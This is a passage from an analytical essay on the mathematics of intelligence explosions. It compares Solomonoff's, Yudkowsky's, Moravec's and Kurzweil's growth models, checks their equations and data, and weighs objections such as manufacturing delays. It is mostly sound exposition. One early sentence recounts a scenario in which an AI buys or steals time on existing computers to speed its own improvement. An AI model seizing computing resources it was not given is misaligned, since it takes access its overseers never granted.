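As an example of k below 1, suppose that work w improves an AI's performance by only the natural logarithm of w. A million units of work then return about 14. Adding those 14 to the original million raises the next return by less than 0.00002, so reinvestment achieves practically nothing. In this scenario Yudkowsky expects Moore's law to break down, partly because faster chips would accomplish so little more that Intel would have no reason to build new factories. The doubling here continues only as long as additional computing is worth paying for, which reverses the usual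 order of explanation.

Yudkowsky favours high returns, mainly on evidence from evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improvements in intelligence do not seem to have become exponentially harder. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It is also thin evidence about how hard it is to improve an AI, because different things may be difficult for natural selection and for engineers.

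In his description of an explosion, the AI begins by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing time on existing computers, so it does not have to wait for new chip factories. That supports his view that AI could take off even if Moore's law had ended. It gives weaker support for calling the law a red herring, because the AI can get vast amounts of computing only if decades of cheaper chips have already filled the world with computers.

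### An argument without a date

Without the curve, the argument offers no way to predict when anything will happen. Moore's law at least seemed to allow a calculation. One could estimate the computing power of the brain, extend the line until a computer matched it, and read off the year. If software is the bottleneck, no such line exists, because nobody knows how many discoveries are still missing or how long each will take. Yudkowsky accepts this, and gives the timing of an intelligence explosion as his example of something people would like to know about it but probably can't.

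The defenders offered dates, mostly as personal judgments. In 2010 Chalmers put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. Good's guesses of 1978 and the end of the twentieth century both failed, as did Yudkowsky's guess of 2021, which he had based on hardware. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 for greater-than-human intelligence is still open, as is Kurzweil's 2005 prediction of human-level AI by 2030.

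A prediction with a time limit of centuries can hardly fail while anyone who made it is alive, which is a fair objection to it. This objection applies less to the conditional part of the claim, that AI able to do AI research would improve at an increasing rate. People can test that part without knowing when such AI will arrive, provided they can measure how much research each improvement takes and how much research the improved system can then do. Yudkowsky asked for something similar in 2013. He wanted each side to write down the returns it was assuming and say which historical observations would prove the other assumptions wrong.

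## The argument that faster computers will speed up their own design

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985) combined Good's argument about thinking machines with Moore's law, although neither depended on the other. He reasoned that computer scientists make computing cheaper, and that once machines can do their work, the same money will buy more of these machines as the price of computing falls. The additional machines would then bring about the next fall in price sooner than the last.

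In later versions of the argument, the researchers become faster instead of more numerous. Solomonoff measured computing power per dollar and Yudkowsky the speed of computers, whereas Moore counted the components on a chip.

### Solomonoff's model

Solomonoff expected the arrival of the first machine with a human's problem-solving ability to depend on finding a general theory of problem solving, rather than on hardware. He thought finding that theory might take from one to 50 years. Hardware would become important once the machine existed. Training the first machine would cost a great deal, but its owners could cheaply copy what it had learned into a second one, and the price of the hardware was halving about every four years.

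The model has two quantities, and both equal 1 at time zero, when such machines start to join the research community. The size of the computer science community, people and machines together, is c. The computing power that a dollar buys is x. If R is the rate of spending on machines, then

dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c.

The first equation has the community growing faster when each dollar buys more computing. The second makes the growth rate of x proportional to the number of researchers. To find the constant A, Solomonoff considered a community that stays at its original size, for which x should keep doubling every four years. That gives A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173 a year. A community twice as large would double x every two years.

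To combine the equations, write the second as dx/dt = A c x, and replace x on the right by (dc/dt)/R from the first:

dx/dt = (A/R) × c × dc/dt.

Integrating from the starting point, where c and x are both 1, gives x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/(2R). Putting this back into the first equation leaves an equation for c alone:

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2.

When c is large, its growth rate is proportional to c². A community ten times as large grows 100 times as fast, so each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. That time is the integral of 1 / [R + A(c² − 1)/2] from c = 1 to infinity.

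| R | Spending per year | Machines equal the human community after | Infinity after | Solomonoff's figure for infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | 0.9 years | 4.5 years | 4.62 years |
| 0.1 | $10 million | 5.3 years | 11.0 years | 11.11 years |
| 0.01 | $1 million | 15.1 years | 21.4 years | 21.51 years |

Solomonoff's printed figures are all about a tenth of a year too high, though this doesn't affect the argument. Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) repeats them, so the error was probably in the original article.

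The dollar amounts come from a rough estimate by Solomonoff. He guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 million in 1985. He assumed that 10,000 such machines, which would have cost $100 billion, would match the world's computer scientists. If the price halved every four years, after forty years it would fall by a factor of about 1,000 to $100 million, which he took as the price at time zero. R is annual spending as a fraction of that price, so R = 0.1 means $10 million a year.

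Cutting the budget by a factor of 100 makes the wait for the infinity less than five times as long, because on a small budget most of the wait is for ordinary progress by human researchers.

Solomonoff thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years, though he did not predict infinitely many researchers. With R = 0.1, the equation gives c = 100 about six weeks before c becomes infinite. By then x has grown about 8,700-fold, or 13 doublings, which would have taken 52 years at the original pace, and the price of computing is halving every two weeks.

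In a note added after the final corrections, Solomonoff wrote that he might have underestimated the cost of a brain's worth of hardware by a factor of 3 to 10. But he thought he had probably overestimated the hardware needed to match the community by at least as much, since the parts of one large machine can share information in full detail, while human scientists have to talk.

The second equation is the weakest part of the model. It implies that a growing research community should have shortened the doubling time even before machines joined it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical analysis of such feedback loops, points out that the industry has needed ever more labor and capital to keep Moore's law going. If so, A falls as computing improves, but Solomonoff treated it as a constant.

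### Vinge's argument from the hardware trend

In the 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge forecast greater-than-human intelligence within 30 years. He based the forecast "largely on this trend", meaning the "amazingly steady curve" that computer hardware had followed for decades. He expected the software to take a lot of trial and error, so the hardware would probably have to become substantially more powerful than a brain before such intelligence appeared. His account of what would follow relied on the design loop, in which faster computers speed up their own design.

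Vinge based the runaway on a feedback loop, not on extending the curve. He argued that once minds greater than human drive progress, they will create still more intelligent minds "on a still-shorter time scale". He compared this to the evolution of humans. Natural selection tests each change on living animals, but people can imagine the results and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that run such simulations much faster than people can would be a further step of the same kind. Vinge gave no equations, and Sandberg notes that the exact equation determines whether the loop leads to infinity or only to faster growth.

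Vinge also described how the forecast could fail. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought computers would match the brain's raw power in 10 to 40 years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of 1,000, and another thought they might be short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, it would take about 20 years to grow by a factor of 1,000 and about 66 years to grow by a factor of ten billion.

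Vinge expected that if the pessimists were right, hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design work needed for further improvement. So he thought the trend both depended on automation and led to it. If the trend cannot continue without automated design, extending it to predict when automation will arrive assumes part of the answer.

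### Two years, one year, six months

Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of the argument in a 1996 web article, "Staring into the Singularity". He wrote that computing speed doubles every two years. Once AIs do the research, he argued, they will still need two years of work to double the speed again, but running on computers twice as fast, they will finish that work in one year. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter quotes the passage in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) as a concise statement of the most compelling argument for a singularity.

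| Doubling | Researchers' time | Calendar time | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 2 years | 1 year | 3 years |
| 3rd | 2 years | 6 months | 3.5 years |
| 4th | 2 years | 3 months | 3.75 years |
| 10th | 2 years | 34 hours | just under 4 years |
| 20th | 2 years | 2 minutes | just under 4 years |

The calendar times form a geometric series with a ratio of one half, so they add up to 2 / (1 − ½) = 4 years. Hutter observes that Moore's law would then imply its own breakdown, through an enormous acceleration rather than the slowdown people usually expect.

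*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* attributes this series to Solomonoff, and Chalmers credits him with the general argument from speed. But in Solomonoff's equations the machines never think faster, and the community grows because someone buys more machines. Adding researchers is not equivalent to speeding them up, because some work has to be done in sequence. Yudkowsky later wrote that ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years.

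Eugene Leitl (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, a reply on a mailing list for futurists, objected to an early wording of the argument. He thought computers were already close to saturation. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can fetch data, was hardly improving, and ever larger programs were using up the gains. His old home computer had started in about a second, while his current one needed a set of tools before he could begin work. His complaint about large programs is weak, because AIs that depended on speed would have a strong incentive to write efficient ones. His point about memory is stronger, because a faster processor does little for a program that spends its time waiting for data.

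In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) replied to similar criticism from the economist Robin Hanson by giving up most of the scenario. He had meant the passage as an illustration of positive feedback, "not a technical argument in favor of it". He conceded that nothing justified an endless series of doublings, or the assumption that AIs would have exactly the abilities of human researchers. He still thought the scenario useful as a minimum, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any increase in intelligence. It is a minimum only in those respects, because it also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work forever, which is close to the most favorable case possible.

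### Calendar time and researchers' time

In 2008, in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky turned the scenario into an equation. He imagined that Intel's engineers were uploads, human minds running as software on the chips that Intel makes. Measure time in units that make the speed of computers grow as

s = e^t

when ordinary humans do the research. This gives speed as a function of calendar time. But engineers design chips, and they may need a certain amount of thinking to make a given improvement, however many calendar years that takes. Yudkowsky therefore replaced t with y, the amount of time the researchers have experienced:

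s = e^y.

For ordinary humans y and t are the same, since a person experiences one year per calendar year. For uploads, experienced time passes at the speed of the computer, so

dy/dt = s = e^y.

Rearranging gives e^(−y) dy = dt. Integrating both sides gives e^(−y) = C − t, where C is a constant, and therefore

y = −ln(C − t).

As t approaches C, y goes to infinity. Speed is e^y, or 1/(C − t), so it doubles each time the remaining time halves. If speed doubles every two years of research, it becomes infinite after 2/ln 2, or about 2.9, years. The 1996 series takes four years because its researchers get no faster until each doubling is complete.

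The argument depends on substituting y for t, and past data cannot show whether that is right, because the two hypotheses predict the same curve as long as researchers think at constant speed. Yudkowsky joked that the data fit equally well with a law under which progress depends on how many times Mars has gone around the sun. He preferred researchers' time because people know that researchers, unlike planets, improve chips.

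That is a good reason to reject the orbit of Mars, but other things also took a fairly constant amount of calendar time. Companies had to build factories, and customers had to use their computers for a few years before replacing them. If either of these set the pace, faster thinking would change little, and the historical curve would look the same as if thinking had set it.

The roboticist Hans Moravec had published essentially the same equation nine years earlier, in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He used "world knowledge" in place of researchers' time, and each fixed addition to knowledge multiplied the speed of computers. Sandberg also describes a version in which Moravec added the computers' contribution to that of a constant number of people. In suitable units, speed is then 1/(e^(−t) − 1), which reaches infinity at t = 0.

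In this version, the explosion could come with little warning. With a two-year doubling time, speed is still within 1% of an ordinary exponential curve 14 years before the infinity, and about 55% above the curve three years before. Decades of steady doubling are therefore not evidence for or against a later explosion, since a plain exponential fits them equally well.

### What the infinity means

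These equations all produce hyperbolic growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking and the quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. A quantity grows exponentially if its growth rate is proportional to its size, dx/dt = kx. It grows hyperbolically if the rate is proportional to a higher power of its size, dx/dt = kx^p with p greater than 1. For large c, Solomonoff's equation has p = 2. Yudkowsky's equation, written in terms of speed, is ds/dt = s², so it also has p = 2.

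Any exponent above 1 is enough to make the equation reach infinity in a finite time. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) solves it for exponents of the form (n + 1)/n and finds that x = (n/(n − t))^n, which reaches infinity at t = n. With an exponent of 2, that happens at t = 1. With an exponent of 1.01, it happens at t = 100, by which time an ordinary exponential would have grown by a factor of about 10⁴³. No real quantity is likely to grow that much, so in practice nobody could tell an exponent of 1.01 from plain exponential growth. The strength of the feedback therefore matters far more than whether the equation reaches infinity.

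Solomonoff warned that infinities in science usually mean that the equations stop being valid nearby. His critical assumption was that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially. The fall had so far depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He saw enough new technology coming for "several more orders of magnitude", but wrote that for discoveries nobody had made yet, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". His scenario needs the cost to fall by a factor of about 1,000 before time zero and another 8,700 after it, about seven orders of magnitude in all, so it may well use up the technologies he could foresee.

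Sandberg reports that several authors fitted a hyperbola to world population, and that it matched the data well, but population growth has fallen below the curve since about 1970. He still thinks such models can be useful. A growth model should be judged by how well it fits before it reaches infinity, and the date of the infinity indicates roughly when a different model will be needed. Physicists likewise use Newton's theory of gravity wherever it works, although it also produces infinities at a point.

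Most defenders accept that physics rules out infinite computation but reply that the limits are very far away. The Bekenstein bound, for example, limits how much information a region of space can hold. For an object of one kilogram and one meter, Sandberg puts it at about 10⁴³ bits. A one-terabyte drive stores about 10¹³ bits, which leaves room for roughly 100 doublings. Hutter makes a similar point about computing power, though he adds that engineering difficulties may stop the process well before physical limits do. The bound is evidence against the claim that computers are already near their ultimate limits, but it doesn't show that anyone can build the machines in between.

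### Factories and experiments

The timetable becomes implausible long before those limits, because thinking faster does not make concrete set or chemicals react any sooner. In Yudkowsky's series, researchers design and manufacture the 20th generation of chips in two minutes. In Solomonoff's model, spending $10 billion a year gives an infinity in about six months, less time than it takes to build a chip factory.

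Yudkowsky avoided this problem by assumption. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, robots, sensors and tools speed up along with the chips, and so does the rest of the economy, which buys the chips and pays for the factories. If tools turned out to be the bottleneck, he would put their rate of improvement into the equation instead. He also considered a period in which chips stop improving until ten years of research have been done. Uploads running 64 times as fast as people would do that research in 57 days. This also works only if the breakthrough that ends the stagnation depends on thinking, or on tools that are also 64 times as fast. He called the whole scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic".

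A former Intel engineer who replied in the comments thought that much faster computers would greatly shorten the time needed to design a chip. He was less sure that they would speed up the development of manufacturing processes, which determine how many transistors fit on a chip. That development takes a lot of physical experimentation, and "much of that wouldn't go faster". So growth in the number of transistors per chip, which Moore's original law describes, may be among the hardest kinds of progress to speed up with faster computers.

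Even a small fixed delay in each doubling prevents growth from becoming infinite in a finite time. Suppose the first doubling takes 18 months of thinking and six months of manufacturing and testing, and only the thinking time halves with each doubling. The first four doublings then take 24, 15, 10.5 and 8.25 months, and later ones continue to shorten towards six months. Ten doublings take about eight years, compared with 20 years if human researchers do the thinking and just under four if everything speeds up. Growth settles to an exponential about four times as fast as the original.

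*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that when improvement comes in separate cycles, capability can reach infinity in finite time only if the time per cycle shrinks toward zero quickly enough. Cycles of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year and so on add up to two years, but the sum of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on grows without limit, even though those cycles also shrink toward zero. If the cycle time has a minimum, capability can't reach infinity in finite time, even if each machine is a trillion times better than the last. Solomonoff's and Moravec's differential equations don't show this requirement because in them every gain takes effect immediately.

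The analysis finds it highly unlikely that cycle times can approach zero. Designing a successor to the most advanced lithography machines takes decades, while improving the way AI companies train a model takes months. Rewriting the software around a finished model can take seconds, but those rewrites alone would probably soon stop producing improvements. The most plausible course it describes starts with exponential growth at a human pace, speeds up as AI takes over the research, continues exponentially at a machine pace, and then levels off.

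This conclusion is much weaker than Yudkowsky's series, but it is not reassuring, because according to the same analysis a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year without changing the shape of the curve. Hutter cites Hanson's work on economic history, in which the world economy's doubling time fell from about 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers to 900 years under farming and 15 years under industry. Hanson suggests that machine intelligence could reduce it to a month or even a week. But he has only two earlier transitions to generalize from, and neither depended on one product speeding up its own design.

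### Faster thought and greater intelligence

Without any of these obstacles, the researchers would be extremely fast, but not necessarily smarter. Chalmers distinguishes a speed explosion, in which ever faster computers run ever faster designers, from an intelligence explosion, in which each generation designs a more intelligent one. Either could happen without the other, or they could happen together, with speed increasing as in the hardware trend and intelligence increasing as in Good's argument. Suppose every two years of research produced a machine twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Because each generation would do its research twice as fast as the last, ten generations would take just under four years, and machines would then be 1,024 times as fast and about 2.6 times as intelligent.

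Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed, would reach any human insight in a thousand years of "doggy living". He called a sped-up human mind only weakly superhuman, and thought strong superhumanity was the better guide to what would follow the singularity. The computer scientist Toby Walsh uses the same comparison to object to the idea of a singularity. As *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarizes his argument, a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks.

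The objection is strong against anyone who infers superintelligence from speed alone, but it does not refute the speed explosion. The researchers in that scenario start out as capable as human engineers, who have kept improving chips for decades, and they only have to do the same work faster. Chalmers answers worries about diminishing returns similarly, arguing that a large increase in speed would produce some of the effects of an intelligence explosion even if intelligence rose only a little.

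Hutter argues that if a simulated world and everyone in it speed up by the same factor, the inhabitants notice only that the universe outside seems to slow down. If a mind speeds up but its surroundings do not, it has more time to consider each observation and should make better decisions, but it receives less information per hour of thought. A researcher running 1,000 times as fast as a person would wait 250 subjective years for a test chip that takes three months to make. Hutter suspects that there is a limit to how much anyone can do with limited information.

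He does not completely separate speed from intelligence. Many AI programs find better answers when they have more computing time, so a faster computer can make them behave more intelligently. Game-playing programs are the usual example, but how much they appear to improve depends on the scale used to measure them. Princeton CITP emphasizes that chess ratings have risen linearly on exponentially faster hardware, which looks like severely diminishing returns. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* replies that the rating is a logarithm. Every 100 points multiply a player's odds of winning by about 1.8, so the same record shows exponential improvement in the odds. The self-improvement claim depends on how much sooner a better machine can design the next one, which chess ratings do not measure.

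Intelligence might also have a maximum. In noughts and crosses, a player who never makes a mistake cannot improve, even with a faster computer. Hutter and a colleague define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and on their scale no agent can score higher than a theoretical ideal. Hutter thinks people are probably far below that ideal, but he admits he cannot rule out that they are close.

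Hutter also thinks an intelligence explosion is implausible with a fixed amount of computing power, even if the algorithms improve. Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and Salamon disagree. If Hutter is right, an intelligence explosion needs a continuing supply of better computers or more of them, and the time taken to manufacture them limits intelligence as well as speed.

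## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil believes that technology began to improve itself with the first tools, whereas Good, Solomonoff and Yudkowsky expected self-improvement to begin once machines take over design. His law of accelerating returns is the thesis that technology builds on itself and so progresses exponentially, with Moore's law as one case. Kurzweil presented the law in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* added a mathematical model. If he is right, the doubling that Moore observed is an early stage of the self-improvement that others predict.

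### Five ways of building computers

Kurzweil measures calculations per second per $1,000, adjusted for inflation, instead of counting components, because this also captures better computer design. He plotted 49 well-known calculators and computers of the twentieth century and sorted them into five "paradigms", or methods of building them: electromechanical calculators like those of the 1890 US census, then relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits, the only paradigm that Moore's law describes.

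Each paradigm follows an S-curve, in which progress is slow at first, then rapid, and levels off as the method approaches its limits. Investors and engineers then put more effort into alternatives, one of which is usually already in use in a niche. In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (2004), a statement for the online magazine Edge, Kurzweil gives vacuum tubes as an example. Engineers kept shrinking them through the 1950s until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum. By then transistors had found a market in portable radios. Growth continued on the transistor's S-curve, and the successive S-curves together form a continuing exponential.

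On Kurzweil's chart, computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2000. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 at the latest, and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes, to become the sixth paradigm.

### Tools that make the next tools

Kurzweil argues that technological progress accelerates because each generation of technology supplies the tools for making the next. In a 2002 talk published by Edge, he recalled that engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper and assembled them with screwdrivers and wire. Half a century later, a designer set some high-level parameters and software worked out twelve levels of detail below them. Kurzweil describes a second feedback loop, in which cheaper computing attracts more money, which pays for faster improvement.

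He sees both loops as a continuation of biological evolution, which also used each of its inventions to produce the next. DNA recorded the results of earlier experiments, and later evolution went faster. In his account, "order" grows, meaning how well information fits a purpose. He offers no unit for order, so people can test the law only on measurable quantities, such as the price of computing.

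The 2004 statement comes close to claiming that technology will improve itself. Kurzweil wrote that innovation multiplies capabilities and that this will continue to accelerate "when the technology itself takes full control of its own progression". In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described machines with access to their own source code, improving their designs in ever quicker cycles. Some critics had argued that progress cannot keep accelerating because it would become too fast for people to follow. Kurzweil replied that machines will take over at that point, allowing the trend to continue.

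In Good's argument, the explosion begins with a new kind of machine and requires no prior trend. In Solomonoff's model, the price of computing halves every four years until machines join the research community, and then the curve bends sharply upward. Kurzweil expects no such break. He attributes the past century's curve to the same feedback he expects from AI, and he thinks AI designers will keep progress on that curve. He can therefore extrapolate the curve to predict dates, which Good could not do, but the dates depend on his being right about what caused it.

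Kurzweil called enough computing power "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence in machines. He expected the software to come mainly from scanning the brain and copying its methods. He also expected people to merge with their machines, so in his view a technology that directs its own progress would still be part of human civilization.

### The equations

The 2001 model has three quantities: V, the computing power that a fixed sum buys; W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers; and t, time. It starts from two assumptions:

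V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V.

The first makes computing power proportional to knowledge. The second says that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, because better computers help people design the next ones. Substituting the first into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, and therefore

W = W₀ × e^(c₁c₂t).

This is a plain exponential. To get the shrinking doubling times on his chart, Kurzweil adds N, the resources that society spends on computing, and assumes that they grow exponentially too:

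N = c₃ × e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV.

Knowledge now grows according to

dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃ × e^(c₄t) × W.

The plain exponential becomes a double exponential here. The growth rate, which used to be the constant c₁c₂, now contains e^(c₄t) and so grows exponentially itself. The solution is

W = W₀ × exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) × (e^(c₄t) − 1)].

The solution printed in the essay is different. Its exponent simplifies to a multiple of t², so the growth rate would rise only linearly. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, gives a double exponential.

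Kurzweil calls the first assumption conservative because innovations usually multiply each other's effects. A better circuit and a better processor design each speed up a computer that already has the other. But the assumption also keeps the curve finite. Moravec's own equations use V = e^W and produce an infinity. He found that the infinity remained with V = e^(√W), and that growth became an ordinary exponential only when he set V equal to W. He thought V = e^W was too optimistic because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete.

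The second assumption is harder to defend. An 1890 census tabulator contributed very little to the design of its successors, so people produced the knowledge for much of the period on the chart. Moravec's equations also give exponential growth when people work unaided at a steady pace, so an exponential trend cannot show that technology was improving itself.

Kurzweil also fitted a formula to the twentieth-century data. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then

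log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 14 months |
| 2025 | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |
| 2100 | 2 × 10⁵⁸ | 4 months |

The second exponential is slow, since the growth rate takes 57 years to double. The doubling time is still eight months in 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity, whereas in Solomonoff's model it falls to two weeks shortly before the infinity.

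That is hard to reconcile with the explanation. In the model, the growth rate is proportional to N, so spending on computing should also have doubled only every 57 years, or grown by about 1.2% a year. But by Kurzweil's account, the computer industry consisted of a handful of projects in the 1940s and had revenues of more than a trillion dollars a year by 2005. If the growth rate had risen in proportion to spending, it would have increased many thousandfold, but by his figures it roughly tripled. A dollar of spending must therefore have bought far less progress than it used to, which the equations don't account for.

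The formula also conflicts with Kurzweil's statement that computing will not approach the limits of matter and energy in this century. Quantum mechanics limits a kilogram of matter to about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Under the formula, $1,000 would buy about 40 million times that much computing by 2100, so growth would have to slow before then.

Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean a period in which growth is so fast that it looks vertical to people without enhanced brains, although it remains finite. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* also considers hyperbolic growth, but Kurzweil rejects it because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine with finite matter and energy, and because he thinks a double exponential fits the data.

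### The dispute with Tuomi

Tuomi argued in 2002 that Moore's law had never been valid. He also denied that computing had become cheaper at an exponential rate. KurzweilAI's *Kurzweil debates 'law of accelerating returns' with Denton, Tuomi* (2003) announced a public debate between Kurzweil, Tuomi and the biologist Michael Denton.

Tuomi relied on economists' estimates of quality-adjusted prices, which measure how much less a buyer pays each year for a computer of the same quality. To show that these prices had not halved every 18 months, he converted the yearly falls into halving times, but he did so incorrectly. He seems to have used the formula for growth, treating a 41% fall as a 41% rise. A 41% fall leaves 59% of the price, so each dollar buys 69% more.

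| Desktop computers in the US | Yearly fall in price | Halving time given by Tuomi | Correct halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–1989 | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
| 1989–1994 | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
| 1994–1999 | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |
| 1995–2000, by another method | 17% | 53 months | 45 months |

The first three rows come from a single study and, once corrected, support Kurzweil's claim that the halving time gets shorter. It is below 18 months by the late 1990s, but it never falls to his figure of one year, and the other method gives a halving time almost three times as long for nearly the same years. For memory chips, the halving time lengthened from 16 months to about 40, as the annual price decline slowed from 41% in the late 1970s to 19% between 1986 and 1996.

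Tuomi's other argument was that the rate of improvement varied too much to count as exponential. Microprocessor prices fell by 12% in 1988 and 66% in 1995. The speed of Intel's processors, in instructions per second, rose about tenfold in ten years, doubling every three years on average, but it did not increase for about three and a half years from 1982. He also doubted that computing power has any single measure, because it depends on the task.

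This last doubt applies even more to Kurzweil's chart than to the price studies, because the chart compares a census tabulator with a personal computer. But by Kurzweil's formula, computing power per dollar grew by more than 14 orders of magnitude over the century. No reasonable change of measure would eliminate that growth, and a few irregular years are barely visible on such a scale. Tuomi's evidence weakens the claim that computing power doubled regularly at any particular interval, but not the claim that its growth was enormous and roughly exponential over the long run.

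Tuomi's more serious challenge concerns what drove the growth. He wrote that exponential growth implies that a technology develops out of its own current state. But the chip industry hit its limits several times, and each time a new market let it keep growing: calculators and digital clocks, then larger computers, the IBM PC in the 1980s, and the internet in the 1990s. Kurzweil's model includes these markets only implicitly, in N, which he assumes will keep growing.

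### Milestones picked in hindsight

Kurzweil extends the law far beyond computing. One chart in *The Singularity Is Near* covers milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, and plots how long ago each one happened against the time until the next. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fall close to a straight line.

An obvious objection is that Kurzweil chose the points. He replied by combining 15 lists of key events from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The physicist Theodore Modis had grouped such events into 28 "canonical milestones", which fell along much the same line. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, Kurzweil said that people can dispute the details of such charts and still get the same powerful trends.

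Using lists compiled by other people rules out the suspicion that Kurzweil picked events to suit himself, but the compilers share a bias because they all live in the present and know recent history in more detail than ancient history. By Kurzweil's count, two billion years passed between the origin of life and complex cells, about half of the time then remaining before the present. Fourteen years passed between the personal computer and the Web, again about half of the time remaining before 2005. If each gap takes up half the remaining time, the series converges on the date when the chart is drawn. An author in 1900 who knew the age of steam as well as Kurzweil knows the age of computers could have drawn a similar line converging on 1900. The line also implies hyperbolic growth ending in infinity, which Kurzweil rejects for computing.

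From this history he concludes that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. He appears to count every decade at the speed it reaches only at its end. Smooth doubling gives about 15,000 years, which is still extraordinary. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, argues that such growth is unsustainable in practice and that, taken literally, the reasoning soon becomes absurd. Kurzweil claims that 20 years' worth of progress would take 14 years from 2000 and then only seven, and Bess objects that if the intervals kept halving, progress would be infinite by 2028. But if the rate doubles every decade, as Kurzweil assumes, the next intervals are about four and a half years and three and a half years, and progress never becomes infinite. The rate would still be a thousand times higher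 after a century, and the milestones are the only evidence that it will keep doubling.

### Whether another S-curve has to follow

Modis drew a different conclusion from the milestones he had compiled. He argued that the overall growth could itself be one large S-curve, in which case change would slow and a new curve would not necessarily follow.

Past data can hardly settle this, because an S-curve looks exponential until it is close to its ceiling. A standard (logistic) S-curve that has reached 1% of its ceiling lies only 1% below the exponential it started on. Less than seven of the original doubling times later, it has reached half its ceiling and lies 50% below the exponential. In one of Kurzweil's own parables, lily pads cover less than 1% of a lake, and seven doublings later they cover all of it. He tells the story to show how suddenly exponential growth becomes visible, but the lily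 pads also have to stop spreading once they cover the lake.

Kurzweil answers that computing has already switched to a new paradigm four times, and that an approaching limit creates pressure for the next switch. He says the usual examples of growth that ends, such as rabbits running out of food in Australia, do not apply because evolution's resources, its own growing order and the variety of its surroundings, are practically unlimited. These are sources of ideas, but a new chip technology also needs factories, energy and buyers. Four switches are also a small sample, and Kurzweil found them by looking back at a technology that had kept improving. Airliners, by contrast, got much faster until jets replaced propellers, and then their speed levelled off for decades, although engineers knew how to build faster ones.

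By 2026, Kurzweil's sixth paradigm had not replaced the fifth, and AI still ran on silicon integrated circuits. Computing per dollar had kept growing as he expected, but mainly because of how designers used the transistors, not because of the change of technology that he thought would sustain the growth.

### Whether the law explains anything

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann doubts that progress is accelerating at all. His *Singular Simplicity* (2008) appeared in the same issue of IEEE Spectrum in which Moore called himself a skeptic. Nordmann's grandmother, born in the 1880s, lived to see electric light, cars, aircraft, antibiotics and nuclear power, and child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80% in her lifetime. Nordmann, born in 1956, had mainly seen computing develop. Even if technology had accelerated, he argues, the line to the singularity would be "nothing but the simple-minded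 extrapolation of an existing pattern". Moore's law predicted the chip industry well partly because companies adopted it as their plan and spent heavily to fulfil it. He sees no reason to expect the same curve in biology or medicine, where a device can take more measurements from a drop of blood without helping a doctor interpret them.

Kurzweil had already answered the point about planning in 2001, when he discussed an IBM scientist's view that Moore's law was only "a set of industry expectations and goals". He replied that computing power per dollar had been growing exponentially since the beginning of the twentieth century, long before there was a chip industry to make plans. This is a good answer, because companies' plans cannot explain that earlier growth, though they may explain why the doubling was so regular after 1965.

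Kurzweil's law is more than extrapolation, because he proposes a mechanism, in which tools help to make better tools, and writes down equations for it. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence shows a pattern and does little to support the mechanism behind it. The exponential part would look the same if people had done all the research unaided, and the double exponential depends on spending that grew far faster than the model allows.

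### The 2024 book

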